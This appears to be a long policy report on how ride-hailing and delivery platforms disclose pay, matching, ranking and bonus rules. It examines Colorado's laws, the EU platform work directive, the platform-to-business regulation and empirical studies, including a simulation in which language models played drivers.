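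When the company offers a trip, it must show the driver the pay before tips, the estimated time and mileage, and the distance and direction to the destination. Once the driver finishes the trip and is available again, a single screen must show what the passenger paid and what the driver received, both before tips, along with any tip. The company must then send a copy that remains accessible for at least a year. Passengers must see the same two totals before the app prompts them to tip.

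The company must also report to the state twice a year, starting on 1 August 2026. The reports include the fare and the driver's pay for one trip in every thousand, and they become public records once the state removes details that identify drivers. A company that breaks the law may have to pay $1,000 to each affected driver or passenger, plus a fine of $100 per violation.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1129* (2024) covers companies that sell deliveries and engage drivers through a digital platform, including shops that deliver their own goods this way. It excludes towing, household moves, and drivers whose earnings the company reports entirely on the tax form for employees. Before a driver accepts a delivery, the company must show the expected pay, with any tip listed separately, along with the number of orders, pick-up address, time and distance. Within 24 hours of the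 delivery, it must report the actual pay, tip, time and distance. Different rules apply to drivers paid for a block of time.

Customers see the total price of their order on the screen that asks for a tip, but the delivery law doesn't require the company to show that price to the driver, or the driver's pay to the customer, so its disclosures don't reveal the platform's fee. Knowing both amounts wouldn't be enough anyway, because the customer also pays for the food. If a customer pays $30, of which the restaurant gets $16 and the driver $6, the platform keeps $8, but someone who knew only the customer's price and the driver's pay might think it kept $24.

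Both laws took effect in stages from early 2025. Uber sued over them that January, arguing that the state was forcing it to publish information that was misleading or would distract drivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Wants Court Halt on Mandatory Info Disclosures to App Users* (2025). The Denver Gazette's *Federal judge rejects Uber’s challenge, lets rideshare disclosure law take effect* (2025) reported that a federal judge refused to block the ride-hailing provisions on 31 January. The deficiencies he cited included Uber's choice of officials to sue. Uber and the state settled in November 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025). The settlement left the ride-hailing law in place without a final ruling on Uber's free speech argument.

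Colorado has not limited the fee itself. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1273* (2026) would have capped it at 20% of the fare for each trip, but a Senate committee postponed the bill indefinitely on 12 May 2026. Its sponsor said drivers were keeping an average of 40% of fares, according to TSS Colorado's *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety*. That is far below the 75% in the British study, but the markets differ, and the definitions of the fee may differ too. The bill counted taxes and other costs that the company pays out of the fare as part of the company's share.

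### What a receipt can and cannot show

Neither of Colorado's 2024 laws defines an algorithm. A ride-hailing company must show what the passenger paid and what the driver received, whether software or an employee set the amounts and whether or not it used the driver's data. It therefore can't avoid the duty by adding a human sign-off or by arguing that the fee is a decision about the passenger. The driver and the passenger can easily check compliance by comparing screens.

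The amounts of money are also hard to define. Colorado excludes toll reimbursements from the driver's pay, but the passenger's total may include them. If a passenger pays $30, including a $4 toll, and the driver gets $15 plus the toll, the company appears to have kept $15 when it kept $11. Shared rides cause a similar problem because each passenger sees the driver's pay for the whole trip, so someone who paid $12 may see that the driver received $20.

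Uber's complaint about misleading figures therefore has some merit, but companies can correct the impression. *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion (“INFO”) #23B* (2025), the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' guidance on the state's ride-hailing law, lets them add information that isn't misleading or confusing. A line for the toll would solve the problem in the example.

A more serious limit is that a receipt doesn't explain the amounts on it. A driver who sees a $30 fare and $15 in pay knows that the platform kept half, but not whether the software raised the fare because of rain or lowered her pay because she rarely refuses trips. In February 2024, Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focused on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", as Binns and colleagues report. Receipts alone can't show how far a company has done this,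 and they don't cover trips that the software offered to someone else.

The state's sample won't fill that gap for individual drivers, because a driver who completes 2,000 trips in six months can expect about two of them to be in it. The sample is better suited to showing whether companies keep a larger share of expensive fares, as Uber did in the UK.

Drivers need both an explanation of the software and a receipt, because the two give different information. They could also check one against the other. If a platform says that the fare doesn't affect pay, but receipts show drivers earning more on higher fares for trips of the same length, at the same time and in the same area, drivers would have reason to question the platform's explanation.

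## Matching and ranking of workers

Ride-hailing and delivery apps use software to choose the worker for each job, while marketplaces for freelancers and household help usually use it to rank workers for the customer to choose from. The European Union's directive on platform work names "access to and the organisation of work assignments" as a subject of automated decisions. That plainly covers assignment by the apps, but it is less clear that it covers ranking on the marketplaces.

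### Nearest car or shortest total wait

Suppose two passengers request a car within seconds of each other, and two drivers are free. The table shows how many minutes each driver needs to reach each passenger.

| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 2 | 4 |
| Driver B | 3 | 9 |

Nearest-worker dispatch takes requests in the order they arrive and sends the closest free driver. Suppose drivers A and B are free when two riders request trips. Rider 1 gets A after 2 minutes, which leaves B for rider 2, who waits 9 minutes, so the two pick-ups take 11 minutes in total. Batched matching collects requests for a short time and compares all the possible pairs. It sends B to rider 1 in 3 minutes and A to rider 2 in 4 minutes, for a total of 7. Rider 1 waits one minute longer, but rider 2 waits five minutes less.

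The matching rule also determines which driver gets the better-paid job. If rider 1's trip pays €30 and rider 2's pays €7, driver A earns €30 under nearest-worker dispatch and €7 under batched matching. Because A was closer to rider 1 than B was, A could easily mistake losing that trip to B for a penalty if A doesn't know about batching.

A limit on pick-up time can leave a driver without a job. In Wang and Fielbaum's simulation of Manhattan, the software matches drivers and passengers every 15 seconds. It makes as many matches as it can, favoring short pick-ups, but never sends a driver who is more than five minutes away. With that limit, nearest-worker dispatch would leave driver B without a job and rider 2 without a car, while batched matching would still serve both riders.

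### What software can consider besides distance

Software can also use a worker's record, as Foodinho's did for time slots. Four common kinds of data would each change who gets work.

An acceptance rate is the share of offers that a worker takes. If a platform uses it to match workers with jobs, a worker who refuses a badly paid job also loses some later ones. Wang and Fielbaum's study contains two opposite rules for refusals. In a small three-zone model, drivers wait in a queue, and one who refuses a passenger goes to the back and gets no requests for the next five minutes. In the Manhattan model, a driver who refuses stays available and can get the next passenger at once. On a quiet evening, a real driver would have trouble telling from the app which rule applied.

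A cancellation rate is the share of accepted jobs that a worker later drops. Platforms have a reason to use it, because a late cancellation leaves a customer waiting. Whether it is fair to workers depends on which cancellations the software counts, since a courier who gives up after 25 minutes outside a closed restaurant has also cancelled.

A single bad rating affects new workers most. A worker with four five-star reviews and one one-star review averages 4.2, while a worker with 99 five-star reviews and one one-star review averages 4.96. If low ratings mean fewer jobs, new workers also have fewer chances to raise their average.

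Predicted acceptance is an estimate of how likely a worker is to take a particular offer. Suppose driver C is 3 minutes from a passenger and takes half of such offers, while D is 4 minutes away and takes 95% of them. If a refusal delays the pick-up by 3 minutes, the expected wait is 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 minutes with C and 4 + 0.05 × 3 = 4.15 minutes with D, so the software offers the job to D. C gets fewer offers as a result, though no one intended this as a punishment, and so has fewer chances to change the estimate.

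Gig workers in India told Kumar and Narayanan that they found task allocation opaque, and some suspected that the apps favoured people who work long hours or have just joined. A platform might have reasons to do either, such as to stop new workers from leaving, but interviews can't show whether the software does so.

### Marketplaces where the customer chooses

Clients search for people to do odd jobs on Taskrabbit and for freelancers on Upwork. Qinlei Wang's *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (2026) describes what the two companies tell workers about these searches. Taskrabbit says that whether a worker appears in search results depends on availability, location, pricing and business factors. Upwork says that its Job Success Score affects a freelancer's search ranking and chances of winning projects.

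Workers on such sites can lose most of their income without losing their accounts, and the sites don't notify them when their ranking drops. Qinlei Wang cites a 2019 study by Alex Wood and colleagues, which found that rating and ranking systems steered work away from lower-rated freelancers. Some of these freelancers stayed on the platform while their livelihoods were at risk.

A worker will find it hard to prove that the platform caused a fall in her bookings. Bookings can also fall because clients' tastes change, demand drops or she edits her profile. Qinlei Wang proposes that platforms keep records linking changes in ranking or eligibility to dates, job categories and the work available at the time. Suppose a gardener had 12 bookings in April and 5 in October. If searches for gardeners fell by only a tenth while her average position in the results fell from 6 to 31, the season explains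 little of the drop, but only the platform has those search and ranking figures.

It is unclear from survey evidence how much income workers lose this way. A 2026 survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority covered 3,830 platform workers in 15 EU countries, and 43% faced a mix of surveillance, competitive incentives and limited freedom over their work. As Qinlei Wang points out, the survey used a convenience sample, so the share may not hold for platform workers in general, and it did not measure how ranking changes affect income.

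### Whether ranking affects access to work

A marketplace can argue that its software does not assign work and that its list of workers is only information, because clients choose whom to hire.

The directive's wording gives this argument little help, because a system counts if it supports a decision, and the definition doesn't say that the platform must make that decision. A ranking could therefore support the client's decision to hire. But workers may ask the platform to explain any decision that such a system supports, so on this reading they could ask why a client preferred one plumber to another, which no platform can explain.

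It makes more sense to treat the ranking itself as the decision. The platform's software included 40 plumbers in a search and ranked one of them thirty-fifth, and the platform can explain that. The directive covers decisions "affecting" access to assignments, so the ranking doesn't have to settle who gets the job. The SCHUFA judgment on credit scores supports this reading, since the court treated a score as a decision where lenders drew strongly on it. The comparison is loose, though, because clients can also see prices, photographs and reviews, and they can scroll down.

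The effect of a worker's position in the ranking varies with the number of workers who match a search. Suppose 60 cleaners match, and clients hire one of the first ten in nine searches out of ten. Each cleaner in the top ten then gets 9% of the jobs on average, and each of the other 50 gets 0.2%. In a village with three cleaners, the order hardly matters. A platform that uses the same software in both places would be unwise to use the village to decide whether the effect is significant.

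When clients sort the results themselves, for example by price, the platform has a good argument that it is only carrying out their instruction. But the platform still chooses the default order and which workers to leave out of the results.

Recital 46 of the directive describes restricting an account as "any limitation" on a worker's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. Only a human may decide to restrict an account, so if every low ranking counted as a restriction, a person would have to approve the results of every search, which the legislators can't have meant. A workable approach would distinguish ordinary ranking, which compares everyone by the same rule, from a step aimed at one worker, such as hiding a profile for a month after a complaint. The platform would have to disclose how both work, but only the second would need a human decision.

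Recital 49 is useful to workers who never appear in the results because it says they should be able to obtain an explanation for "the lack of a decision" as well as for a decision. The article that creates the right doesn't repeat those words, so a court could use them only to interpret the article.

### The platform-to-business regulation

Some self-employed workers had a right to information about rankings before the directive, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150*, known as the platform-to-business regulation. It protects businesses that reach consumers through services such as online marketplaces and app stores, and a cleaner who works alone can be such a business.

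Article 5 requires these services to set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. Better Regulation's *Article 5 Ranking*, a legal database entry, shows that the United Kingdom kept the same rule after leaving the EU. Because the parameters belong in the terms, a platform that changes them would normally have to give at least 15 days' notice. The regulation also covers "dimming", which means making a business less visible, for instance by lowering its ranking. A platform that dims a business's listings must give the business a statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect.

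Self-employed workers qualify only under certain conditions:

- **Direct dealings.** The service must aim to bring about transactions between the worker and the customer. A driver probably falls outside the regulation if the platform sells the ride to the passenger and pays the driver for the work.
- **Consumers.** The worker must offer services to private individuals acting outside their trade or profession. A translator on a site open only to companies gets no protection.
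- **Location.** The worker must be established in the EU and serve consumers there.
- **Terms.** The platform must set the terms unilaterally. The fact that some negotiation took place doesn't by itself take the contract outside the regulation.

Workers who qualify keep their rights under Article 9 of the directive. But Article 11(5) excludes them from the directive's rules on explanation and human review, because the regulation has its own complaint procedures. So a self-employed cleaner who serves households would use the regulation's complaint procedures, while a self-employed translator who serves only companies could demand a review under the directive.

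This arrangement may not last. In 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law that would repeal the platform-to-business regulation, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Dutch government set out its concerns about the repeal in Rijksoverheid's *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus* (2026). Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The regulation remains in force for now, as negotiations with Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

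Repealing the regulation could leave a gap in workers' protection. According to Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal*, a law firm's analysis, the proposal would end some provisions without replacing them. The analysis also raises the question of how courts should read references to repealed laws. Article 11(5) of the directive contains such a reference, because it uses the regulation's definition of a business user to identify the excluded workers. If courts kept using that definition after a repeal, the household cleaner could lose the regulation's complaint procedure without gaining the directive's. Legislators could avoid this by amending Article 11(5) at the same time.

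### Whether workers would game a rule they know

Some of the gaming that platforms cite when they object to disclosure is harmless. A driver who learns that short pick-ups count will wait near the station, where passengers are. One who learns that cancellations count more heavily against drivers than refusals will turn down doubtful jobs instead of accepting and later cancelling them. The serious cases involve false inputs, such as bought reviews or a faked location, and drivers who act together to create a shortage.

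Keeping a pricing formula secret doesn't reliably prevent serious driver shortages. Wang and Fielbaum cite a 2020 study by Schröder and colleagues, which documented unusual shortages caused by dynamic pricing at 137 locations around the world. Drivers there didn't need to be told the formula, because they could learn enough from the prices on their screens. Improving the pricing rule can help more than hiding it. In a theoretical model by Yu and colleagues, also cited by Wang and Fielbaum, a minimum price removed the cycles that arose when drivers logged off at low prices and came back for the surge.

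Wang and Fielbaum tested part of the objection directly in a simulation. They compared informed and uninformed drivers under two policies for moving idle cars, a reactive one that follows lost requests and an anticipatory one that follows a forecast. A language model played each driver and saw fares, recent requests and that driver's own history. In half of the set-ups, the drivers also received six paragraphs of rules on matching, fares, offers to relocate and the effect of their own behaviour. The researchers wrote these to the level of detail that Article 9 requires. In a multiple-choice test beforehand, the models answered every question about the rules correctly.

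The researchers first simulated ten drivers in three zones, using two language models. Disclosure raised drivers' income and the share of passengers served with both models and under both policies. It raised the platform's profit in three of the four combinations of model and policy. The Manhattan simulations, with 500 drivers, used requests from New York taxi records for one Wednesday in March 2016. Drivers there rarely refused passengers without disclosure, and almost never did with it.

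Under the reactive policy, disclosure reduced the platform's profit by 3.7% because drivers began accepting paid moves, not because they cheated. Before they knew the rules, drivers had turned down most of these moves but had often then driven to the same places unpaid. Losing this free work is a poor reason for the platform to keep a rule secret.

Drivers did not gain much either. Disclosure lowered their average income by $2.80 a day under the reactive policy and raised it by $4.70 under the anticipatory one, out of more than $500. These results suggest that explaining the rules mostly made drivers easier to direct.

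Some drivers profited at others' expense, but not because of disclosure. In one version, 100 of the 500 drivers made their own choices and the rest obeyed every instruction. Under the reactive policy, each independent driver earned about $21 a day more than if everyone had obeyed, while each obedient driver earned $4.50 less. When the independent drivers knew the rules, the gain fell to about $7 and the loss to $2.70.

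The simulation leaves out much of what platforms fear. Its drivers couldn't log off to create a shortage. They had no memory beyond the short history in each prompt, which limited their chances of learning tricks over time or coordinating. The matching rule used only location and time in Manhattan, so there were no ratings to inflate or acceptance records to protect. The rule also stayed the same in every Manhattan run, and the comparison shows the combined effect of disclosing all the rules. The study is therefore good evidence that drivers can understand a plain account of a simple system without disrupting it, but much weaker evidence about a system that scores them.

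The EU's platform-to-business regulation does not require platforms to reveal details that would let people game the ranking, as Qinlei Wang notes. Article 9 of the directive has no such exception, but it leaves some room in how much detail platforms must give. For example, a platform can tell drivers that repeated trips with the same passenger may lead to a fraud check without revealing that the check starts at the fourth trip. Hiding that refusals reduce later offers would be much harder to justify, since honest drivers need to know that before they refuse.

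### Three borderline ways to hand out work

On a first-come job list, the first worker to tap an open job gets it. The platform's software decides who sees the list, when each alert goes out and whose tap came first, even if the platform says that workers assign the jobs to themselves. If everybody sees every job at the same moment, the platform can disclose this in one sentence. If workers with high scores see new jobs ten minutes before others, the list is a ranking in practice, and the platform should explain the score. Even a list shown to everybody at once can favour people with fast phones or programs that tap for them, so workers would benefit from knowing whether the platform blocks such programs.

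Listing workers alphabetically can affect their access to work as much as ranking them by ratings. If a platform that takes bookings and payments lists its 60 cleaners by name, and clients rarely scroll, someone called Adams would get far more work than someone called Young. The platform would therefore have to disclose that it ranks by name. Disclosure may encourage a cleaner to trade as "AAA Cleaning", but anyone who looks at the list can already see the rule. The platform could avoid favouring names early in the alphabet by starting the list at a different letter each day. A site that merely displays people who offer a service may not be a digital labour platform, in which case the directive doesn't apply to it.

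Software may suggest a driver for each job to a human dispatcher. A dispatcher who handles 40 jobs an hour will probably accept most suggestions, but the directive covers the software whether or not the dispatcher follows them. A dispatcher might also override the software, perhaps to give a friend the airport trips, and a description of the software wouldn't reveal that. If the screen shows only a map of the cars and the dispatcher picks one, the platform has to disclose only the monitoring, not the dispatcher's reasons for choosing a driver.

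## Bonuses, ratings and game-like incentives

Platforms usually can't order self-employed drivers to work at particular times, so they use rewards, scores and messages to influence when and how much drivers work. An early account, *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016), is based on nine months of following Uber drivers' online forums and interviews with seven drivers. Uber let drivers choose their hours, but when drivers tried to log off, it sent some of them messages about high demand. Drivers who followed its forecasts of busy areas did not always find higher fares there.

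### How the main forms work

A completion target pays a lump sum once a worker finishes a set number of jobs in a set period. *Rideshare Transparency* gives the example of an Uber "Quest" that pays an extra $25 for ten trips. Some targets only guarantee minimum earnings. One driver told the researchers that an offer of $200 for 40 rides paid nothing extra if those rides had already earned $200. Other targets are set in earnings rather than jobs, so workers need to know which earnings count. Uber excludes tolls, cleaning fees and tips on passenger rides, but counts up to $8 of a tip that a delivery customer adds in advance.

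A streak rewards an unbroken run of work. According to DoorDash's *Earn free weeks of Platinum status*, couriers who complete 200 consecutive deliveries while holding the company's top status can keep that status's benefits for seven days, even if their ratings then fall below the required level.

Status tiers sort workers into levels with different benefits. DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating* adds up points for six factors: acceptance rate, completion rate, customer rating, punctuality, quality and orders in the last 30 days. The total places a courier in the Silver, Gold or Platinum tier. Higher tiers get higher priority for well-paid orders, according to DoorDash's *Dasher Rewards Program*. Under DoorDash's *New York City Dasher Rewards Program*, Platinum couriers can also book shifts six days ahead, Gold couriers three and Silver couriers two, and only Platinum and Gold couriers qualify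 for a weekly bonus.

Surge maps colour the areas where drivers can earn more. The platform chooses the extra pay, although the maps look like maps of demand. *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (2026) treats each zone's bonus as an amount to set within a budget, and tests whether paying it raises the platform's net operating profit.

Log-off prompts appear when a worker tries to stop. They may mention high demand, an unfinished target or the money still on offer.

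Passengers or diners give the ratings, but the platform averages them and decides how the average affects workers. In a notice on the Colorado labour department's website, DoorDash warns couriers that they can lose "certain opportunities" or their account if their rating is below the company's minimum.

### Why a personal target is a pay decision

Suppose a platform pays all drivers €10 a trip. It offers one driver a €60 bonus for completing 40 trips in a week, and a second driver the same bonus for completing 60. If each driver just reaches the target, the bonus adds €1.50 per trip for the first and €1.00 for the second. If both complete 50 trips, the first earns €560 and the second earns €500.

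The platform has a commercial reason to set different targets. Suppose the first driver usually completes 36 trips a week and the second 55. To reach their targets, the first must complete four extra trips and the second five, so the €60 bonus costs the platform €15 per extra trip for the first driver and €12 for the second. If the second driver also had a target of 40, the platform would pay €60 without gaining any extra trips.

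Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), engineers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, write in *A General Framework for Budgeted Threshold Incentives on Request* that a bonus target should be just above a rider's usual number of deliveries. Riders ignore a target that is far out of reach, and one they would reach anyway doesn't lead to extra work. Their software groups riders by recent activity, predicts how many deliveries each group will make, and picks one bonus plan per group that fits the budget. Their test used five groups, with 108 possible plans for each.

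Such targets are personal only in that a rider's record determines which group the rider is in. That is enough to make them pay decisions, because the same work would earn a different sum if the rider had a different record. Riders also have reason to worry that working more will raise their next target. If a driver increases to 40 trips a week for a month, the software may treat 40 as normal and set the next target at 44, so the same €60 adds €1.36 per trip. A driver who knew the rule might do fewer trips before the platform set the next target.

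In The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Quest Review*, an Uber driver who compared offers with others in the same city also found that the bonuses differed, and concluded that they depended on earnings. The comparison is small, but it fits the method that Wu and colleagues describe.

The form of a bonus affects what couriers earn even if everyone gets the same terms. In March 2024 Uber Eats stopped paying "Boosts", an extra sum for each order, in the UK and moved to Quests alone, according to Rodeo's *A quest for the truth* (2024). Uber told couriers that it didn't expect average earnings to change, but many couriers could earn less even if the average stayed the same. With a Boost of £1 per order, a courier who stops after 35 orders gets an extra £35. With a Quest of £40 for 40 orders, the same courier gets no bonus.

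### What incentives do to hours, acceptance and earnings

Economists disagree about how drivers respond to better pay. *Understanding working time and relocation choices of ridehailing drivers* (2024) sets out the two main theories. In one, drivers work longer on days when they earn more per hour, while in the other they stop once they have earned a set amount for the day. If the second theory holds, higher fares can shorten a driver's day, and a bonus target set just beyond the driver's usual stopping point can lengthen it.

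The largest recent study examines an earnings guarantee. In February 2024 Lyft began promising drivers at least 70% of what passengers paid each week, after external fees, and showing them how it divided each payment. It started in major markets and extended the promise nationwide three months later. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) uses this delay to compare drivers in Los Angeles with drivers in two neighbouring markets, across 47 million rides. The change raised weekly hours by 8.6% to 33.3%, depending on the statistical model. Drivers also earned more per trip and per hour.

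The range is wide, and the guarantee and the new information were introduced together. Drivers may have shifted some of the extra hours from rival apps, since early results suggest that those who use several apps responded more strongly. Still, the study shows that a platform can get more hours from drivers without a target or a streak.

There is less evidence on bonuses themselves. In *Forced Volatility*, Sekharan, Kasliwal and colleagues (2026) collected pay screenshots from couriers for Blinkit, a fast grocery service in Delhi. In 23 weekly records, incentives averaged 828 rupees on top of 2,537 rupees of base pay, and made up 23.5% of earnings on average. That share was about half a percentage point lower for each extra rupee couriers earned per order. The researchers conclude that platforms use incentives to control when, where and how much people work.

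That may well be right, but 23 records can't establish it, especially as the researchers filled some gaps with averages. It is more certain that much of a courier's income depended on incentives, and that couriers got little notice of them because Blinkit did not show the incentives for the coming days or weeks.

Even Meituan's engineers, who have far better data, lack a direct measure of how much longer riders work when offered a bonus. Wu and colleagues calculate that a randomised trial of nine offers on five groups of riders would take 18 weeks. They had real delivery records for 3,000 riders but mostly simulated how riders would respond to an offer. Their results therefore show that the planning method works if riders behave as assumed, but provide little evidence of how real riders respond.

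None of these studies isolates the effect of a bonus on acceptance, though a tier gives workers an obvious reason to accept more offers. Suppose a tier requires a courier to have accepted 70 of the last 100 offers, and the courier has accepted exactly 70. Refusing a €3 order could then drop the courier from the tier. If the tier's better orders are worth €25 a week, it makes sense to accept the bad one.

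Drivers' complaints about promotions are mostly about understanding the offers. *Rideshare Transparency* used a language model to sort Reddit posts by Uber and Lyft drivers. Promotions accounted for 11,490 of the 31,340 complaints about missing or misleading information, and 6,679 of the promotion complaints concerned how incentives work or how to qualify for them. These counts are rough because the model often flagged concerns that human readers did not find in the same posts. People who post on such forums also tend to be unhappy. Some of the nine drivers interviewed for the paper had stopped chasing bonuses. One expected a $19 surge to shrink to $8 before they arrived.

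### Ratings as monitoring

A customer rating easily meets the European Union directive's definition of an automated monitoring system, even if it has no significant effect on the worker.

There is good evidence that ratings work as a form of management. *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance* (Savchuk, 2025) describes a study by the economists Susan Athey, Juan Camilo Castillo and Bharat Chandar of 6.9 million UberX rides in Chicago in early 2017. Uber warned drivers with low ratings and removed those who did not improve enough. Phone data showed that warned drivers handled their phones less, kept a steadier speed and took more efficient routes, and the improvement lasted after Uber told them they were no longer at risk of removal. The researchers also ran a randomised experiment, in which drivers who got detailed feedback on individual trips improved more than the control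 group, and the worst drivers improved most.

The study also found that passengers preferred shorter trips. Drivers have little control over trip length, so a low average rating may partly reflect the jobs the platform's software assigned.

As with Foodinho's rider scores, a platform has to explain how much a rating counts only if the rating supports a significant decision. Under DoorDash's *DashPass Highly Rated Dashers Benefit Terms & Conditions*, for example, couriers are more likely to get some orders if they have a rating of at least 4.7 and complete at least 95% of the orders they accept. A European platform with that rule would be using the rating to decide access to work, so it would have to disclose how much the rating counts.

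### Whether a prompt is a decision

A prompt is harder to classify. The software that chooses when to send it probably relies on tracking, which the monitoring definition covers, but the prompt itself doesn't monitor anyone. It may also be an automated decision, depending on how one reads "decisions that significantly affect" workers.

A platform can argue that its messages don't bind drivers, since a driver who reads "Demand is high, keep driving?" can tap "no" and keep the same contract and pay. The first Dutch ruling on Ola gives this argument some support. According to *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the district court accepted that several of Ola's systems had some effect on drivers' behaviour but found no proof that the effect was significant. The court treated automatic deductions differently because they affected the drivers' rights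 under their contract.

That support has weakened because the appeal court largely granted the drivers' requests in 2023. Both rulings also applied data protection law, while the directive has its own list of subjects, which includes working time.

Many prompts also affect drivers' pay or access to work. For example, software may set a price by offering €8 extra for one more trip, or it may end a driver's streak or lower their priority the next day if they log off. In these cases the platform should disclose the rule behind the message, even if the message only announces it.

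Prompts that offer no money and carry no consequence for ignoring them are difficult to classify. If they keep a driver on the road for ten extra minutes on 230 evenings a year, they add about 38 hours of work. The platform can measure this effect by withholding the prompt from a random group of drivers. A platform that keeps a prompt because tests show that it lengthens shifts would be inconsistent if it claimed that the prompt has no significant effect on working time. Without such evidence, the platform has the better argument, since almost any app feature influences behaviour a little.

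Even then, Article 9(1)(c) of the directive requires the platform to include "whom to ask to stay online" in its list of automated decisions. Article 12 forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers, but it protects only those with employee status. Article 7, which also protects the self-employed, bars platforms from processing data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. A platform therefore couldn't time its messages to moments when software judges that a driver is anxious about money.

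### A flat bonus, a badge and a tier

The directive covers a €60 bonus for every driver in a city who completes 40 trips, even if a manager chose the terms and they don't depend on any driver's record. Software determines which trips count and who has reached 40, and therefore what drivers earn. A fixed rate per kilometre is covered for the same reason. The explanation would be short, and useful to a driver whose fortieth passenger cancelled. A €50 holiday gift to everyone with an account is not covered, because the software only makes the transfer.

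A badge for completing 500 trips probably has no significant effect if it brings no money and only the driver sees it, but the platform must still disclose the monitoring used to award it. If customers see a badge when choosing a cleaner, it may affect the cleaner's access to work. A badge for working 14 days without a break may also have a significant effect, even if it brings no money, because safety and working time are on the directive's list.

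A tier that unlocks better jobs is the easiest of these cases. DoorDash's tiers affect access to orders, working time and, in New York, pay. DoorDash already publishes the six factors behind its tiers, but a European platform would also have to disclose how much each one counts and tell workers before changing the tiers. DoorDash reserves the right to change or revoke its Platinum Pass at its sole discretion, but such a clause would not remove a European platform's duty to give notice.

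| Practice | Automated decision-making system | Automated monitoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Same bonus for everyone who reaches a target | Yes | Yes, for the count of trips |
| Target based on the worker's record | Yes, including how the record affects it | Yes |
| Badge that only the worker sees | Probably not, unless it encourages unsafe hours | Yes, if software tracks work to award it |
| Tier that unlocks better jobs | Yes | Yes |
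| Customer rating that affects no decision | No | Yes |
| Log-off prompt with no money or consequence | Only if it significantly lengthens work | No, apart from the tracking behind it |

### Laws and proposals that name incentives or quotas

Few texts expressly require platforms to disclose incentives. The directive mentions them only in its preamble. Colorado's vetoed bill on individualised pay would have gone further by counting them as wages.

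A quota resembles a completion target but traditionally carries a penalty instead of a reward. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* describes how software in warehouses measures each worker's pace and managers can use the scores as grounds for sanctions or dismissal. California's Assembly Bill 701 (2021) requires large warehouse employers to give each employee a written description of every quota, including any penalty for missing it. The law applies to employees and to quotas that the employer assigns or requires, so it would not cover self-employed couriers or voluntary bonus targets.

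De Stefano's *Platform Workers Convention*, a draft treaty for trade unions and labour lawyers finished in early 2023, adapts the Californian definition of a quota to gig work. It defines a quota as a standard by which a worker "is recommended, assigned or required" to work at a set speed or complete a set number of tasks within a set time. The platform must also be able to make a decision that significantly affects the worker's conditions, including earnings, if the worker falls short.

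The word "recommended" matters most for gig work. A platform that offers €60 for 60 trips doesn't require anyone to complete them, but it recommends a number and withholds the €60 from a driver who completes 59. On a natural reading, that makes the target a quota. The definition requires only a decision that significantly affects earnings, so the target can qualify even if, as a platform would argue, missing a bonus isn't a penalty.

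De Stefano's draft uses the definition to limit quotas. A platform could not set a quota that prevents workers from resting or using a toilet, or act against a worker who misses such a quota. The draft's article on disclosure doesn't mention quotas, but it would require more disclosure than the directive in one respect. Platforms would have to explain the main parameters of their monitoring systems as well as their decision-making systems, so a courier could learn how a rating is calculated even if no decision depended on it.

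Two other proposals would make information about incentives public. *Rideshare Transparency* proposes regular reports on the inputs and outputs of platforms' algorithms, including those behind promotions. Kumar and Narayanan propose a public catalogue of helpful and harmful app designs in India, with "false urgency" among the harmful ones. The catalogue could cover a misleading log-off prompt without anyone having to settle whether the prompt is a decision.

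## What makes a firm a platform that must disclose

A delivery company has to explain its app's prices, rankings and bonuses only if the law treats the company as a digital labour platform. The European Union's directive on platform work and the ILO's Convention 193 both define that term partly by the software a firm uses.

### The four conditions in the EU directive

Under Article 2(1)(a) of the directive, a digital labour platform is a person or company whose service meets four conditions:

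1. The firm provides the service at least partly at a distance and by electronic means, such as a website or an app.
2. It provides the service at the request of a recipient.
3. The service involves, as "a necessary and essential component", the organisation of paid work by individuals, online or in a particular place.
4. The service involves the use of automated monitoring systems or automated decision-making systems.

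The firm's own location doesn't matter. The directive covers a Californian company if people do the work in the EU.

Most modern service firms meet the condition on electronic means. A cleaning company that takes most bookings by phone and a few through its website meets it, because the condition includes the words "at least in part".

The condition on requests excludes firms that decide what work to do and when. A bus company, for example, sends out its drivers whether or not anybody has asked for a trip. A household's booking of the same cleaner every Friday does count as a request, because recital 19 covers repeated requests as well as single ones.

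Most disputes are likely to concern the organisation of work. Recital 20 sets the minimum at "a significant role in matching" the demand for a service with an individual who is available for a specific task and has a contract with the platform or an intermediary. Processing payments can be part of organising work, but it isn't enough on its own. For example, a publisher might find an illustrator through a friend, then use a website to log the illustrator's hours, take screenshots and pay the invoices. The website monitors the work closely, but it didn't match the illustrator with the publisher, so its owner is probably not a platform.

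The work must also be essential to the service, as in the recital's examples of passenger transport, delivery and cleaning. A furniture shop that offers to send someone to assemble a wardrobe could argue that assembly is a minor extra. That argument would fail if the shop sold assembly separately to anyone with a flat-pack wardrobe.

None of the four conditions requires the workers to be self-employed or the firm to resemble Uber. A plumbing company with ten employed plumbers, an online booking form and software that assigns each call to a van seems to meet them all. The company's best argument that it is not a platform is recital 19, which contrasts platforms with "traditional forms of ride hailing or transport service dispatch".

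But that contrast depends on the use of automated systems to organise work. A taxi office whose dispatcher answers the phone and radios the drivers is traditional in this sense. Once the office installs software that tracks the cars and sends each booking to the nearest one, it has the features that distinguish a platform, according to the recital. A court might still want to exempt long-established trades, but Article 2 contains no such exemption and a recital cannot create one.

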